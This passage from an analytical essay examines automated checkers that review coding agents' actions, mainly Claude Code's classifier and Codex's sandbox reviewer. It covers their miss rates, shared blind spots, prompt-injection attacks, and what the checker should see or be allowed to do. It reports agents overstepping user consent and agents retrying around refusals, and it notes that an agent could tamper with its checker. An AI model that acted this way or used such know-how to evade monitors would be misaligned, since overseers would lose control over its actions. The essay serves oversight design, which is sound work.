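The covariance between the agent's errors and the checker's errors is positive if both tend to fail in the same situations. Shared training makes this more likely, because a checker similar to the agent will tend to miss the same mistakes the agent misses.

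Ghanem hypothesizes that ρ exceeds 1 for related models but hasn't measured it. The closest published figure comes from Ron and colleagues, whose programs failed together 3.7 times as often as unrelated programs would have. But that figure describes overlapping failures among 48 programs, so it can't be used as the ratio between one agent and its checker.

The ratio has two weaknesses. It will exceed 1 even for an independent checker if the agent's own errors are subtler than the planted ones. Its maximum also depends on how many planted errors the checker misses. If a checker misses half of them, ρ can't exceed 2, even if it misses every error the agent makes. Operators should therefore look at the two miss rates as well as their ratio.

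### What a second model adds

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 wrong payments, and a model that checks them misses 20%, or 200. The operator can add a second model that also misses 20% of errors when used alone, or a program that compares each account number with the supplier's record.

The second model's value depends on the correlation r between the two models' misses. It will miss a share 0.2 + 0.8r of the remaining 200, by the formula for correlated misses. Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.39, and the most similar pair reached 0.60, so reasonable assumptions are 0.4 for models from different families and 0.6 for models from the same family.

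| Second check | Caught of the 200 | Still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family (r = 0.6) | 64 | 136 |
| Model from a different family (r = 0.4) | 96 | 104 |
| Model with unrelated misses (r = 0) | 160 | 40 |
| Account rule, if 60% of the 200 went to a wrong account | 120 | 80 |
| Account rule, if 20% of the 200 went to a wrong account | 40 | 160 |

A model from a different family catches 50% more errors than one from the same family, but far fewer than an unrelated checker would. The account rule catches more than the different-family model if over 48% of the remaining errors involve a wrong account. The operator also knows exactly which errors the rule doesn't cover, and could tell a model to concentrate on those.

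A real experiment had a similar result. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors.

The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. A cheap model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing alone. The experiment used planted errors, so it can't show whether Claude is especially prone to miss its own mistakes.

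### How checkers perform in use

Model checks are now routine in coding. By November 2026, Claude Code's interactive sessions started with automatic approval on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Claude Code checks an agent's actions with fixed rules and a model. The rules let the agent read files and edit those in its project without further review. Other actions go to the model, which first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews that action again with written reasoning. Anthropic found that the quick check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second review cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

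That trade makes sense for routine coding. For a small group of actions that could do serious harm, an operator might prefer to have a person review every one that the quick answer blocks. If an agent made 100 production changes a month, that would add only eight or nine false stops.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can change only certain files and can't reach the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent reviews actions that need to go outside the sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The coding agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three. Without the reviewer, the user would have received 720 requests. According to OpenAI, the user must still give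 permission for Codex to control other apps on the computer.

| Checker | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Cleanup and restart jobs, often with vague instructions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
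| Codex | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex | Artificial cases with an attacker's instructions | 0.7% | 0.9% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because each company wrote its own tests. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Codex's 0.9% is the share of user-approved actions that were refused, and some of those refusals may have been right.

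The 81% figure comes from the separate test that BestHub describes. The fixed rules apparently let through 51 of the 142 actions that should have been stopped, so the model never checked them. The model missed about 70% of the rest. The result is better evidence about unclear instructions than about everyday work.

Unclear instructions also explain most of the misses Anthropic examined. The model usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history.

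Anthropic reports that in the experiment with paid testers, the checker missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers as a further check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a decent automatic check, though a careful engineer might add more.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 attacks hidden in content that agents would read, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval on. This is weak evidence for the checker, because only 0.09% succeeded without it. The result for Codex is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

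### What the checker should see

Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a checker that received this claim could accept it. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the checker got worse at recognising when the agent had overstepped. When the checker received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

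A model's visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence of what it is doing.

Hiding the results of tool calls also protects the checker from attackers. A web page might contain instructions telling the agent to upload a file of passwords. The checker never receives the page, so it sees only an upload that the user didn't request. Attackers can still influence the tool call through the agent, so Anthropic also scans incoming text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

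The same problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The helper receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it seems authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the helper gets it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

The checker may lack the information it needs to judge an action. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. At PocketOS, the checker would have received a volume ID with no sign that the volume was in production. The gate should look up such facts and pass them to the checker, without relying on anything the agent reports.

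Anthropic has since started showing the checker whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and which uncommitted work a command could destroy. It made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated checker caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

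### What the checker may do

A checker should be able to refuse an action or pass it to a person, but not give the agent new standing permissions. An attacker who fools a checker that approves actions individually gets one bad action through, but a permanent rule would allow more without the attacker having to fool the checker again. Codex's reviewer, for example, can let an agent leave the sandbox, but it decides on one proposed action at a time.

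A checker should not be able to approve certain actions. Claude Code's checker is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to run the command themselves or leave automatic mode. In automatic mode, Claude Code also ignores a user's broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python script, because those scripts would otherwise run without being checked.

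The agent must not be able to change the checker either. Fokou runs the checker as a separate process whose rules the agent can't edit. Fixed rules settle most cases, and a model judges only those that need more context. This system blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks, though Fokou designed both the system and the tests. The separation is still worth copying, because an agent trying to get past an obstacle might otherwise tamper with the checker.

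After a refusal, both Claude Code and Codex tell the agent the reason and let it look for a safer route. Mistaken refusals therefore cause little disruption, but an agent that keeps trying gets more chances to have a dangerous action approved. If three versions of a dangerous action each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Claude Code therefore brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

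### Testing the checker with planted errors

A checker needs to be tested with planted errors as much as a human reviewer does, but the source of the errors matters more for a checker. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions they had just generated themselves. A checker that does well on a fixed set of errors from other sources may therefore do worse on errors made by the agent it checks.

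An operator should therefore test the checker on real errors collected from the agent as well as on errors planted from elsewhere. Comparing the miss rates on the two sets gives Ghanem's ratio. The operator should keep part of the test set hidden from whoever tunes the checker, as in Apollo's second round, and repeat the test whenever either model changes, because an update can alter which errors the two models share.

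### Why not check everything with a model?

Model checks are cheap, and Anthropic no longer charges users on its individual and team plans for the extra computing. But the low price alone may not justify running a model check on every action instead of sorting actions into tiers.

False stops are one reason for caution. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 20 wrong. At Anthropic's published error rates, the checker would stop about 17 of the wrong actions and 40 correct ones. If only one action in 10,000 were wrong, the checker would still stop 40 correct ones. Most false stops only require a retry, but delaying an antibiotic or blocking a response to a break-in could do much more harm.

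People can easily mistake a checker's false stops for successes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the checker is useful. But if the checker wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would need to examine the refusals to find out how many were right.

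Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Running the same checker on more actions doesn't help with errors it can't detect, and adding similar models helps only a little. An automatic check is also unlikely to detect when the user's instruction names the wrong account.

Automatic checks may also make people less careful. Ghanem cites research in which both experts and novices stopped monitoring closely when a system was usually right, and training did little to prevent this. A developer who knows a model has already approved a change could easily look less closely, as the newer nurses in the 2026 trial seem to have done when they worked in pairs.

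On the other hand, someone who gets three requests a day can examine each one far more closely than someone who gets 720. The requests that reach them are also more likely to contain a real error, which should help keep them alert. But they never see the errors the checker approves, so someone also needs to review a random sample of approved actions.

An operator can reasonably run a model check on every action that fixed rules can't settle, as long as wrongly stopping an action does little harm. For actions that could do severe and permanent harm, a person should still decide, and should record that decision before seeing the model's result.
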